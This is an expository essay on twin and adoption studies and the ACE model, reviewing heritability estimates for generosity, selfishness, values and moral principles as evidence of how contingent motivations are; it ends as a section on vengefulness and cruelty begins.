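# What behavioral genetics says about how contingent an agent's motivations are

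## How do twin and adoption studies separate genes, upbringing and everything else?

Behavioral genetics is the study of why people differ in how they think, feel and act, and of how strongly those differences are associated with differences in their genes. Its two classic methods are twin studies, which compare identical twins with fraternal twins, and adoption studies, which compare adopted people with their biological and adoptive relatives. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who framed the subject as nature versus nurture, was the first to propose using twins to study it. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, dates the first twin and adoption studies of behavior to the 1920s, when researchers applied both methods to scores on the newly devised intelligence tests. Later researchers have used questionnaires to study many other traits, including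 kindness, cruelty and political conviction.

Twin and adoption studies bear on whether an agent, meaning anything that acts on its own motivations, would want different things if its origin or history had been slightly different. For a person, a slight difference might be another draw from the same parents' genes, a childhood on another street, or an illness at the age of four. Some people who think about powerful AI systems use the human evidence to answer the same question about those systems, but the evidence has to make sense for humans before anyone applies it to AI.

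A motivation is contingent if a realistic change to the agent's origin or history would have changed it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes observes in *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) that people born Catholic or Muslim have mostly kept that affiliation as adults, at least in name. A Catholic's wish to attend Mass therefore probably depends on the home they grew up in. A motivation is overdetermined if many different starting points and histories would have led to it. Hunger is overdetermined, because children come to want food in every kind of family. A lever is something a person can deliberately change that reliably shifts a motivation in a known direction. For example, Byrnes notes that parents who practice an obscure hobby make their children much more likely to share it, so practicing the hobby is a lever on the children's interests.

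A motivation can be contingent without anyone being able to control it. If it depends on accidents that nobody can foresee or arrange, it could easily have been different, but nobody could have chosen how.

### Heritability is a share of the differences between people

The ideal test would be to raise genetically identical people in different surroundings. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* imagines two students, one 6′2″ tall and the other 4′2″, who are each cloned, with each clone raised in the other student's surroundings. If the clones reach the same heights as their originals, genes produced the gap. If the heights swap, the surroundings produced it. If both clones end up at 5′8″, the most likely result, genes and surroundings each had a part. Botanists can run this experiment on plants, but researchers studying people have to look for cases where something close to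 it has already happened. Identical twins are two people with the same genes, and adopted children grow up in homes that their genetic parents did not make.

To turn such cases into numbers, researchers work with variance: the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. In the simplest account, the variance in a trait is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and heritability is the genetic part as a share of the total:

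V(total) = V(genes) + V(environment)

heritability = V(genes) / V(total)

Suppose scores on a generosity questionnaire have a variance of 50, of which 20 is associated with genetic differences between the respondents. The heritability of the score is then 20/50, or 0.40.

The broad version of the ratio counts every kind of genetic difference, while the narrow version counts only additive effects, where each gene variant contributes a fixed amount regardless of the person's other variants. Non-additive effects depend on combinations of variants. In the encyclopedia's example, an organism is 1 unit high with two copies of variant *a*, and 2 units high with one or two copies of variant *A*. The second copy of *A* adds nothing, so adding up a fixed contribution from each copy can't give the right height in every case. Combinations can also involve variants at different places in the genome.

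Byrnes suggests quickly guessing a trait's heritability by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA and asking how much less the trait would vary. Eye color would vary far less, so its heritability is high. Height would vary somewhat less, so its heritability is medium. Native language would vary as much as it does now, so its heritability is zero.

A trait that depends wholly on genes can have a heritability close to zero. Genes build arms, for example, but almost everyone has two, and the few exceptions come mostly from accidents. If everyone had the same DNA, the number of arms would vary almost as much as it does now. The philosopher Ned Block (1996) makes the same point about fingers in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*. Their number varies mainly because of injuries and problems in fetal development, such as those caused by the drug thalidomide. Block also gives the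 reverse case. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, even though no gene codes for earrings, because wearers and non-wearers differed by a chromosome.

If all humans share a motive to about the same degree, much as they share having two arms, twin and adoption studies have no variation to divide. They can't show whether the motive is firmly built in or taught by every human society. Heritability therefore gives no information about the motives that look most overdetermined, and the research covers only the part of human motivation in which people differ.

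Heritability also doesn't apply to a single person. Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence and race, once explained a 60 percent heritability on television as 60 percent of "the IQ in any given person". Block calls this a plain error. A heritability of 0.40 for generosity does not mean that 40 percent of anyone's generosity is genetic. It describes one population in one range of circumstances, and it changes when either does. If environments become more uniform, heritability rises even though nobody's genes have changed, because genetic differences make up more of the remaining variation.

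### From twin correlations to A, C and E

Researchers usually estimate these shares with the ACE model, which divides the variance in a trait into three proportions that add up to 1. A is additive genetic variance. C, for "common", is the shared environment, meaning non-genetic influences that make children raised in the same home alike. E is the nonshared environment, meaning everything apart from genes that makes them differ, including chance and measurement error.

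Researchers measure a trait in both members of many twin pairs and calculate two correlations between the twins' scores, one for identical pairs and one for fraternal pairs. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score predicts the other's perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help predict it at all. If the things two people have in common account for some share of the variance in a trait, their scores should correlate by that share.

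Identical twins who grow up together have nearly all their genes in common and all of the shared environment. Their correlation, written rMZ for "monozygotic", should therefore be:

rMZ = A + C

Fraternal, or "dizygotic", twins also have the shared environment in common, but on average only half of the genes that vary between people:

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves half of A, so A is twice the difference between the correlations. Subtracting A from rMZ gives C. Whatever keeps identical twins from matching perfectly must be E, because it is the only component of the model in which they differ.

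A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

If identical twins correlate at 0.45 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, C = 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, and E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. In that population, 40 percent of the variance in the trait is associated with genetic differences, 5 percent with the shared environment and 55 percent with everything else.

The proportions differ for other traits. *Nurture might be nature* (Hart, Little and van Bergen, 2021) describes a test of how many words second-grade twins could read correctly in one minute. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.84 and fraternal twins' at 0.46, which gives A = 0.76, C = 0.08 and E = 0.16.

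Calculating A and C involves doubling, which magnifies errors. If the fraternal correlation in the first example were 0.28 instead of 0.25, A would fall from 0.40 to 0.34 and C would rise from 0.05 to 0.11. Small samples can easily produce an error of that size, so the second decimal place of a twin estimate is seldom worth arguing over.

The formulas can also give impossible results. If the fraternal correlation were 0.20, C would be −0.05, but a share of variance can't be negative. Sampling error can cause this, but otherwise researchers usually suspect non-additive genetic effects. Fraternal twins share about half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, so where combinations matter, their resemblance falls below half that of identical twins. Two correlations are too few to estimate both C and non-additive effects, so in such cases researchers replace C with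 a non-additive term, D. The formulas are named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer, who introduced the idea informally and then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejected it because it ignored this kind of variance.

C is narrower than "the effects of family life" because it covers only influences that make siblings more alike. If a divorce makes one child cautious and another reckless, those effects count toward E, even though both children lived through it. C also extends beyond the home. *Personality Genomics* (2025) includes influences in the womb and the wider surroundings shared by children who grow up together. E is the remainder. The model doesn't specify what it consists of, and researchers still disagree over how much of it is identifiable experience and how much is luck.

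The three shares indicate how contingent a trait is on each source. Different genes or a different E would have given a person a noticeably different level of the trait in the first example. A different ordinary home would have mattered less, though more than "5 percent" suggests. The effect on a person's score is proportional to the square root of the variance share, so a home one standard deviation above average in whatever affects the trait would shift it by about 0.22 of a standard deviation. The corresponding figures are 0.63 for genes and 0.74 for E.

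All three shares, including the genetic share A, are evidence of contingency, because the same parents could have had a child with different genes. High heritability means that a motivation depends more on which genes a person happened to get than on the other things that varied in that population, so it does not make the motivation overdetermined.

### What adoption adds

Adoption studies can estimate the shared environment directly, whereas twin studies infer it by subtraction. Adoptive siblings, who have different birth parents but grow up in one family, share a home and are in principle no more genetically alike than two strangers, so their correlation is itself an estimate of C. Birth parents and the children they gave up for adoption share half of the varying genes but no home, so any resemblance between them points to genes, and on the additive model their correlation should equal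 half of A. Resemblance between adopted children and their adoptive parents comes from the environment those parents provided.

| Pair | What the two have in common | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | Nearly all genes, and a home | A + C |
| Fraternal twins raised together | Half of the varying genes, and a home | A/2 + C |
| Adoptive siblings | A home | C |
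| Birth parent and adopted-away child | Half of the varying genes | A/2 |
| Identical twins raised apart | Nearly all genes | A |

Researchers can use this table to test one design against the other. If the twin estimates of A = 0.40 and C = 0.05 are right, adoptive siblings should correlate at about 0.05, and birth parents and their adopted-away children at about 0.20. The test is useful because the two designs have different weaknesses. How similarly people treat identical twins doesn't affect a comparison between adoptive siblings. Byrnes points out that non-additive genetic effects, which can push the twin estimate of C below its true value, cannot distort that comparison either, because adoptive siblings have no special genetic resemblance.

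*Beyond additive genetic effects* (2025) reports correlations in school performance across millions of pairs of Norwegian relatives. They were about 0.85 for identical twins, about 0.50 for fraternal twins and ordinary siblings, and about 0.15 for adoptive siblings. The twin formulas give C = 2 × 0.50 − 0.85 = 0.15, which matches the adoptive siblings' correlation, though the figures are rounded and school performance is only one trait.

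Agreement of this kind can also mislead if researchers overlook the age of the people they measured. Early twin research attributed about 25 percent of the variance in cognitive ability to the shared environment. Seven small studies of adoptive siblings seemed to confirm this, with an average IQ correlation of 0.25, but they had tested children. In 1978, as Plomin recounts, Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg published results for 100 pairs of adoptive siblings aged 16 to 22, and the correlation was −0.03. Two further studies of adoptive siblings past adolescence averaged −0.01. The home had influenced the children's test scores, but that influence faded as they grew up, so an estimate of C applies only to the age at which it was measured.

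*Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many studies, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Non-additive genetic effects, which depend on combinations of genes, could explain the gap, because identical twins share every combination and other relatives share few. Something else about being an identical twin could also make these pairs more alike than their genes alone would. The twin figure is roughly right as a measure of all genetic influence if the first explanation is correct, but too high if the second is. Adoption studies help reveal the gap but cannot by themselves show which explanation is correct.

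### What the two methods assume

The simple formulas hold only under certain conditions. For the twin method, the main ones are these:

- Being identical does not in itself lead people to treat a pair of twins more alike in ways that affect the trait.
- Parents are no more alike in the genes that matter for the trait than two random members of the population.
- The effects of gene variants add up, and do not depend on combinations.
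- A given gene variant has the same effect in every kind of home.
- People with particular genes do not systematically end up in particular surroundings.
- Twins who take part are typical of the population, and researchers measure identical and fraternal pairs equally well.

The adoption method has assumptions of its own:

- The pregnancy has no lasting effect on the trait, so birth mothers pass on nothing but genes.
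- Agencies do not match children with adoptive families who resemble their birth families, a practice known as selective placement.
- Children have no contact with their birth families that could affect the trait.
- Adoptive homes differ from one another about as much as homes in general do.

Researchers have put several of these assumptions to the test, and how far the heritability figures deserve trust depends on the results.

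### Three laws and an average

By 2000, the findings were so consistent that the psychologist Eric Turkheimer summarized them as laws in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean*. The first is that all human behavioral traits are heritable. The second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes. The third is that genes and families do not account for a substantial portion of the variation in complex behavior. In the ACE model, this means that A is above zero, C is smaller than A, and E is large, as in the example with A = 0.40, C = 0.05 and E = 0.55.

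Turkheimer accepted that people might claim many exceptions to the laws, but he was mainly concerned that readers would mistakenly take the laws as a victory for nature. Identical twins let researchers measure the total influence of genes while knowing almost nothing about how any gene works. Researchers have no matching tool for the environment. He imagined a world that also contained "identical environmental twins", people whose experiences were the same moment by moment, and others who shared exactly half of their experiences. Researchers there could measure the total influence of the environment just as precisely, while knowing just as little about how it works. On this view, genes appear to matter more than the environment in large part because researchers have a better tool for measuring their influence.

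He did conclude firmly that a correlation between parents and the biological children they raise can no longer count, by itself, as evidence that the parents' behavior shaped the children. If the children of depressed mothers grow up depressed, they might have done so in another household too, and the same is true of kind parents with kind children.

The broadest test of the laws came fifteen years later. *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, a total of 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, from eyesight and skin conditions to personality and social values. On average, identical twins correlated at 0.64 and fraternal twins at 0.34. The studies' average estimates were 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for the shared environment's share of the variation. No trait had an average heritability of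 zero.

The twin formulas give a heritability of 0.60 and a shared environment of 0.04 when applied to the average correlations of 0.64 and 0.34, but the reported averages are 0.49 and 0.17. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap to how researchers choose their models. When a study's correlations imply a positive C, researchers fit a model with a shared environment. When the correlations imply a negative C, they switch to a model with non-additive effects, which doesn't estimate C. The reported average for C therefore lacks the negative estimates that would offset the overestimates, which makes it too high and the average for heritability too low. Figures calculated from the raw correlations avoid this bias, though they still depend on the assumptions behind the formulas.

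Polderman and colleagues also found that in 69 percent of cases the correlations were consistent with a simple pattern in which identical twins correlate exactly twice as strongly as fraternal twins. This pattern is expected if additive genetic effects alone make twins alike. But a study with few pairs can seldom rule it out, so the finding supports that explanation less than it seems to. About a third of the studies used American twins, while 5 percent came from Asia, 0.5 percent from South America and 0.2 percent from Africa. The averages therefore mostly describe rich countries, where homes differ less than they do across the world.

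With those limits in mind, these averages are a useful baseline. A heritability of about one half is ordinary, so finding it for generosity or cruelty would not mark either as unusually genetic. *Beyond Heritability* (Johnson, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2009) gives a common range of 20 to 50 percent for personality, so a figure somewhat below the overall average would not be surprising either. A large estimate for shared environment would be more informative. The traits that Polderman and colleagues classed as social values had one of the lowest average heritabilities in the collection and a reported shared environment of 0.27, compared with a general average of 0.17. Religion and spirituality, conduct disorders and education also showed signs of a substantial contribution from the home.

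## How heritable are generosity and selfishness?

Published heritability estimates for generosity range from about 0.10 to 0.87, and much of that spread comes from how researchers measured generosity. Some studies asked mothers whether their children share, some asked adults to describe themselves, and some gave people money and recorded how much they kept. These methods differ in measurement error and in whose opinion they record, so an average of their results would not mean much.

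### Children, as their mothers and teachers see them

Prosocial behavior is psychologists' term for voluntary acts meant to benefit other people, such as sharing, helping and comforting. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, followed 9,424 pairs of British twins. Parents rated the children at ages 2, 3, 4 and 7, and teachers rated them at 7. In the parents' ratings at age 2, genes accounted for 32% of the differences between children (A = 0.32) and the shared home for 47% (C = 0.47), leaving 21% for E. By age 7, genes accounted for 61% and the shared home for 3%, leaving 36% for E. The home's influence on IQ scores fades in a similar way, but over a longer stretch of childhood.

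Teachers' ratings at age 7 largely confirmed the weak shared environment and the high heritability. This matters because one parent usually rates both twins, and a parent who thinks well of children in general will give both high marks. That makes identical and fraternal pairs look more alike by the same amount, which raises the estimate of C. Some of the 0.47 at age 2 could be parental optimism. But this optimism could explain the fall only if it disappeared by age 7, which would require parents to rely less on general impressions once they had more behavior to go on.

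Toddlers differ in how much concern they show for someone in pain, even when researchers rather than parents record their behavior. *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008) describes a study of 409 pairs of young twins. Mothers and examiners pretended to be in pain while researchers recorded how the children responded. Children who showed more concern than others at one age tended to do so at later ages too, and those who showed more concern for their mother tended to show more for the examiner.

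Knafo and Plomin also asked why a child's standing relative to other children changes over time. Genes contributed to both stability and change, so a child who becomes kinder relative to others between 3 and 7 may do so partly for genetic reasons. The nonshared environment contributed mainly to change. An experience that only one twin has may therefore change that child's behavior only temporarily, but measurement error would produce the same pattern because it varies from one occasion to the next.

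Most of this research comes from Western countries. Hur and Rushton's *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (2007) was, to their knowledge, the first twin study of prosocial behavior outside the West. In telephone interviews, the mothers of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged 2 to 9 rated each child on five statements about sharing, helping and being kind. In the published estimates, genetic differences account for 55% of the variation in ratings (A = 0.55), nonshared environment and measurement error account for 45% (E = 0.45), and shared environment accounts for none.

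The estimate of zero for shared environment (C) comes from a modeling decision. The full model gave A = 0.42, C = 0.17 and E = 0.41. Hur and Rushton then removed C because the model fitted the data almost as well without it, and most of C's share of the variance moved into A. With 514 pairs, this test could easily miss a real shared-environment effect of 0.17, and they acknowledge that the sample was small for this purpose. The South Korean results fit a modest influence of the home about as well as they fit none.

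They also weakly support the idea that the influence fades. Fraternal twins correlated at 0.36 at age 2 but only 0.03 at ages 7 to 9, while identical twins correlated at 0.63 at both ages. For the older group, the simple formula gives an impossible A of 2 × (0.63 − 0.03) = 1.20. This may be due to chance, since there were only 94 pairs of that age, or to non-additive genetic effects. Another possible explanation is that mothers exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins, describing one as kind and the other as difficult. That would spread fraternal twins' scores further apart than identical twins' scores, but Hur and Rushton found no difference in the spread.

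Another study, by Scourfield and colleagues, shows the same trend with age. Parents and teachers rated 619 pairs of twins. Heritability was 0.46 at ages 5 to 10 and 0.87 at ages 11 to 16, while the contribution of shared environment fell from 0.30 to zero.

A single score for prosocial behavior may hide differences between its parts. In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked the mothers of 183 pairs of 7-year-old Israeli twins to rate their children on 21 statements, and sorted the statements into five facets. Heritability was 0.76 for empathic concern, 0.67 for sharing, 0.56 for social concern, 0.47 for kindness and 0.44 for helping. The estimated contribution of the shared environment was zero for every facet except kindness, where it was 0.35. The nonshared environment and measurement error (E) made up the rest, from 0.18 for kindness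 to 0.56 for helping.

These figures are rough. Only 57 of the pairs were identical, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the heritability of helping ran from 0.18 to 0.64. The result for kindness, which meant a positive outlook on other people, has a further problem. Identical twins' kindness scores correlated at 0.81, but the internal consistency of each facet, a standard measure of how reliably a set of statements measures one thing, was between 0.61 and 0.79. It is odd for two children to match each other more closely than the statements about one child match among themselves. Internal consistency can understate reliability, but a likelier explanation is that the same mother filled in both forms. If so, part of what the study counted as shared environment for kindness is the mother's own outlook.

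### Adults describing themselves

Adults usually rate themselves, so no single person's opinion affects both twins' scores. According to Hur and Rushton, several studies have found that about half of the variance in adults' altruism, empathy and social responsibility is genetic. They add that by adolescence the rest comes mainly from the nonshared environment. Self-reported generosity is therefore about as heritable as the average human trait.

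One exception is a study of adults' self-reports, mentioned by Knafo-Noam and colleagues, in which helpfulness and compassion had genetic origins in common but empathy was not heritable. Some of this inconsistency probably arises because "empathy" covers two different things. Emotional empathy is sharing what another person feels. Cognitive empathy is understanding what they feel, which both nurses and con artists need. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, pooled 13 twin studies of emotional empathy and 15 of cognitive empathy, and found that emotional empathy was more heritable.

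Emotional empathy matters more for a question about motivation, since someone who feels another person's distress has a reason to relieve it. Cognitive empathy is closer to a skill, and children may pick up skills at home. In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) found that the shared environment affected one part of cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what someone is feeling from the face and other cues. Upbringing may therefore affect how well people recognize others' feelings more than how much they care about those feelings.

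### Choices with money at stake

Economists distrust questionnaires because people can call themselves generous without giving anything away. They prefer games in which players keep whatever money they don't give away. In the trust game, one player receives a sum and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. In *Heritability of Cooperative Behavior in the Trust Game* (2008), Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues had twins in Sweden and the United States play this game and estimated the heritability of their behavior at about 0.10 to 0.20.

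A player in the trust game may send money out of kindness or as a gamble on getting more back. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give away, and the decision is final, so giving can't be a gamble on a return. In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (2009), Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues had Swedish twins play the dictator game and also tested their appetite for financial risk. They estimated that genetic differences explained about 20 percent of the variation in these preferences, well under half the usual figure for questionnaires.

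Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, studied twins in Japan using a third kind of game, the public goods game. Each member of a group chooses how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member does better by keeping their own money and taking a share of everyone else's. The twins first said how much they would contribute without knowing what the others were doing, and then how much they would contribute if the others gave various amounts. Heritability was relatively low for both types of decision, but it was higher when the others had contributed more.

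So heritability varied with the situation, even though the people and their genes were the same. One possible reason is that in a stingy group both generous and selfish people hold back, the generous ones because they don't want to be exploited. In a generous group, people who want to contribute no longer have that reason to hold back, so they behave differently from people who want a free ride.

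Heritability can also depend on how a choice is framed. *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not* reports an experiment in which some female twins chose how much of their own money to send to another player, and others chose how much of the other player's money to take. Genes but not shared upbringing partly explained how much the twins sent, while the reverse was true of how much they took. The result for taking is one of the few in this area to suggest that the childhood home has a lasting influence on how adults treat others. It would be much stronger evidence if other teams replicated it in larger samples.

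### Why one-off games give lower figures

The simplest explanation is noise. A single choice depends on a person's lasting disposition, but also on whether they understood the rules, what they guessed about the other player and what mood they were in. Twins don't have these accidents in common, so the ACE model assigns them to E. If a fraction *r* of the variance in a measure reflects the lasting disposition, then:

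measured heritability = r × heritability of the disposition

Suppose that the disposition to give has a heritability of 0.50, and that 40 percent of the variance in a single choice reflects it. The measured heritability will then be 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, which is what the giving study found. Averaging several choices cancels some of the noise. For *k* equally good choices, the fraction that reflects the disposition rises to:

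k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging five choices raises the reliability to 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.77, and the measured heritability to 0.38. Questionnaire answers are already averages of this kind, because each one sums up how a person has behaved on many occasions.

The explanation only works if games measure a lasting disposition. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* provides good evidence that they do. Among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, willingness to cooperate at a cost to oneself was stable across settings and over time. The games could not distinguish genetic from environmental causes of this stability, but they were clearly measuring more than chance.

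Noise is probably not the only explanation, because questionnaires may also overestimate heritability. They measure how people see themselves as well as how they behave. If people differ for genetic reasons in how flatteringly they see themselves, estimates based on questionnaires will include those differences in the heritability of generosity.

Questionnaire studies also sometimes disagree with one another. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) drew its conclusion from a Dutch sample of about a thousand people. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) found heritabilities of 0.57 for trust in people generally and 0.51 for trust in friends among more than 7,000 British adolescent twins. Both studies used questionnaires rather than games played for money, so that difference in method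 can't explain the disagreement. The British sample was much larger, which favors its estimate, but it was also younger, and trust may depend on different things at 16 than at 40.

Whether variation in a person's choices counts as noise depends on the question. If a player misreads the instructions, their choice isn't evidence of their motives. But if someone gives away half their money on Monday and a tenth on Friday, both choices were real, and the recipients got different amounts. Researchers are right to average out such differences when they want to estimate a lasting disposition. The low heritability estimates from games, however, are the better guide to what a person will do on a particular occasion, and they imply that circumstances matter a great deal.

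### Selfishness

A selfish person in the full sense puts their own gain first and may exploit others to get it, whereas someone can score low on generosity because they are timid or inattentive. Psychologists have studied selfishness through the Dark Triad, three overlapping traits measured in the general population. Machiavellianism is cold, insincere manipulation. Narcissism combines excessive self-love, a sense of superiority and a readiness to use people. Psychopathy, in the milder form measured in the general population, combines little remorse with impulsiveness and thrill-seeking.

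Vernon, Villani and colleagues (2008), in *A Behavioural Genetic Investigation of the Dark Triad and the Big 5*, had adult twins rate themselves on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Heritability was high for psychopathy (0.64) and narcissism (0.59). But the home the twins grew up in explained a substantial share of the variation in Machiavellianism, which is unusual for an adult personality trait.

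The sample was small, and small samples are especially bad for measuring C. The standard error of a correlation, its typical distance from the true value, is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, where *n* is the number of pairs. In a study with 100 identical and 100 fraternal pairs and true correlations near 0.5, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.075. The formulas for A and C double some of these errors and combine them, so the 95 percent margin is about ±0.42 for A and ±0.33 for C. Such a study could report a shared environment of 0.30 when the true figure was zero. Halving the margins would require four times as many twins.

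A larger study of nearly the opposite trait makes the Machiavellianism result look doubtful. Honesty-Humility, one of the six broad traits in the HEXACO model of personality, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. In *A Behavioral Genetic Study of Relationships Between Humor Styles*, Veselka, Schermer and colleagues analyzed the self-ratings of 1,186 pairs of adult British twins. Identical twins correlated at 0.36 on Honesty-Humility and fraternal twins at 0.14, and the estimates were A = 0.35, C = 0.00 and E = 0.65. Unlike Hur and Rushton, they kept C in the model even where it didn't improve the fit, so the zero is an estimate, with a confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.11.

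If the home had a strong lasting influence on how manipulative adults are, it should also have shown up in how sincere and fair they are. Still, with an upper limit of 0.11, a home one standard deviation above average in whatever promotes honesty could raise a child's score by up to a third of a standard deviation. The sample is also lopsided. The twins' average age was 56, and about 92 percent of the pairs were women because the twins had originally signed up for research on osteoporosis and osteoarthritis.

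The Machiavellianism result could also be right only because upbringing affects how cynical people are about others. The standard questionnaire for the trait covers people's view of human nature as well as their own conduct. One statement is that anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble. A person could learn that belief from cynical parents without becoming greedy or insincere. This explanation would fit with the game in which distrust, but not trust, depended on shared upbringing. Two small studies with different measures are weak evidence for it, but a large twin study could test it by analyzing the statements about belief separately from those about conduct.

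The heritability of 0.35 for Honesty-Humility is well below the 0.59 for narcissism and 0.64 for psychopathy. Veselka and colleagues note that the lower reliability of their short questionnaire probably reduced their estimates. The wide margins of error in the Dark Triad study could account for the rest of the gap. Psychopathy scores also reflect impulsiveness and thrill-seeking, which aren't forms of selfishness, so 0.64 would be a poor estimate of the heritability of selfishness even if it were exact for psychopathy.

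### Values and moral principles

Values are the abstract goals that people consider important in life, and one of the main dimensions on which they differ is directly about generosity and selfishness. It runs from self-transcendence, or giving priority to the welfare of others, to self-enhancement, or giving priority to one's own success and power. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all published twin studies of values. In most of these studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 0.245 to 0.857. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the nonshared environment contributed to every value.

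The range is wide, and its lower end is probably too high because it includes only statistically significant results. A small study can reach significance only with a large estimate, so many low estimates are left out.

Children already differ in their values before adolescence, when many theories suppose that people form them. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath had 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 report their own values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam did the same with 174 pairs of 7-year-old Israeli twins in *Values in Middle Childhood*, which cites the German study as evidence of a genetic contribution before adolescence. Since the children answered for themselves, a mother's opinion of her twins can't have produced that result.

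Timothy Bates recently studied moral principles rather than values, using the answers of 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*). Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and the scale splits it into two parts. Impartial beneficence is a commitment to everyone's well-being without favoring any person or group. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt or coerce some people for a greater good. One statement about beneficence is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could go to an effective cause. One about harm is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds (*OUS English Original*).

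The heritability of impartial beneficence (caring about everyone's welfare) was 0.58, and that of instrumental harm (accepting harm as a means to that welfare) was 0.42. Bates found minimal evidence of shared environmental influence on either, so the share of variance due to nonshared environment and measurement error must be about 0.42 and 0.58 respectively. The two traits were largely independent genetically.

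*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only direct test published before it found little evidence that genes influence moral judgments. That test measured morality differently, with questionnaires based on a theory of several basic moral concerns, so Bates's percentages may apply only to these particular statements and not to moral judgment in general.

| Trait and source | Twins | Who rated | A | C | E |
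|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior, Knafo and Plomin | UK, age 2 | Parents | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Prosocial behavior, Knafo and Plomin | UK, age 7 | Parents | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Prosocial behavior, Hur and Rushton, full model | South Korea, ages 2–9 | Mothers | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Empathic concern, Knafo-Noam and colleagues | Israel, age 7 | Mothers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Helping, Knafo-Noam and colleagues | Israel, age 7 | Mothers | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
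| Giving money away, Cesarini and colleagues | Sweden, adults | None (real choices) | about 0.20 | – | – |
| Honesty-Humility, Veselka and colleagues | UK, adults | Self | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Impartial beneficence, Bates | Australia | Self | 0.58 | near 0 | about 0.42 |
| Instrumental harm, Bates | Australia | Self | 0.42 | near 0 | about 0.58 |

### Is being good one trait?

These numbers can all be estimates of the same quantity, the heritability of goodness, only if people who are good in one way are also good in others, and for the same genetic reasons.

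The Israeli study has the best evidence that different facets of prosocial behavior reflect a single trait. All five facets correlated with one another, at between 0.39 and 0.57, and a single underlying factor fitted the pattern well. The heritability of that factor was 0.69, and nonshared environment accounted for the rest of the variation.

To test whether the same genes affect two traits, researchers compare one twin's score on the first trait with the other twin's score on the second. If they do, these cross-correlations should be higher in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. For example, Knafo-Noam and colleagues found that one twin's kindness correlated with the other's helping at 0.39 in identical pairs and 0.11 in fraternal pairs. But the choice of which twin goes first is arbitrary, and swapping the twins gives correlations of 0.24 and 0.23, which show no sign of shared genes.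 The two versions should agree, and their disagreement is another consequence of having only 57 identical pairs.

Even if the mothers' ratings are taken at face value, the common factor accounted for only 35 to 57 percent of the variance in each facet, and some of the rest was genetic too. The common factor may also partly reflect the mothers' general impressions of their children. A mother who considers her daughter a good child is likely to rate her as helpful, generous and kind alike, which would make the facets look more closely related than they are in the daughter's behavior. Knafo-Noam and colleagues deliberately relied on one rater to avoid mixing different sources of error, but this left no other ratings to check the mother's against.

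Bates's results make a single trait less plausible. The overall utilitarianism score had a heritability of 0.52, but a score can be substantially heritable without reflecting a single inherited disposition. If two unrelated traits count equally toward a total, the heritability of the total is the average of theirs. The average of 0.58 and 0.42 is 0.50, close to the figure for the overall score. Any questionnaire that adds up sharing, honesty, sympathy and fairness and labels the sum altruism could likewise produce a heritable score without measuring a single trait.

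If the two parts really are independent, a person born with different genes could have cared far more about strangers without being any more reluctant to hurt someone to help them. Someone who gives away most of their income might also approve of torturing innocent people to save a larger number, so we can't infer from a person's generosity whether they would harm others for a good cause.

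## How heritable are vengefulness and cruelty?

There is little direct evidence on the heritability of vengefulness or cruelty. One large twin study asked adolescents about vengefulness, but its results seem to be publicly available only in a press release. A few experiments have tested whether twins are alike in how they punish or retaliate. No twin or adoption study seems to have estimated the heritability of sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. The figures quoted for cruelty are mostly estimates for callousness, psychopathy or crime, which are only proxies for it.

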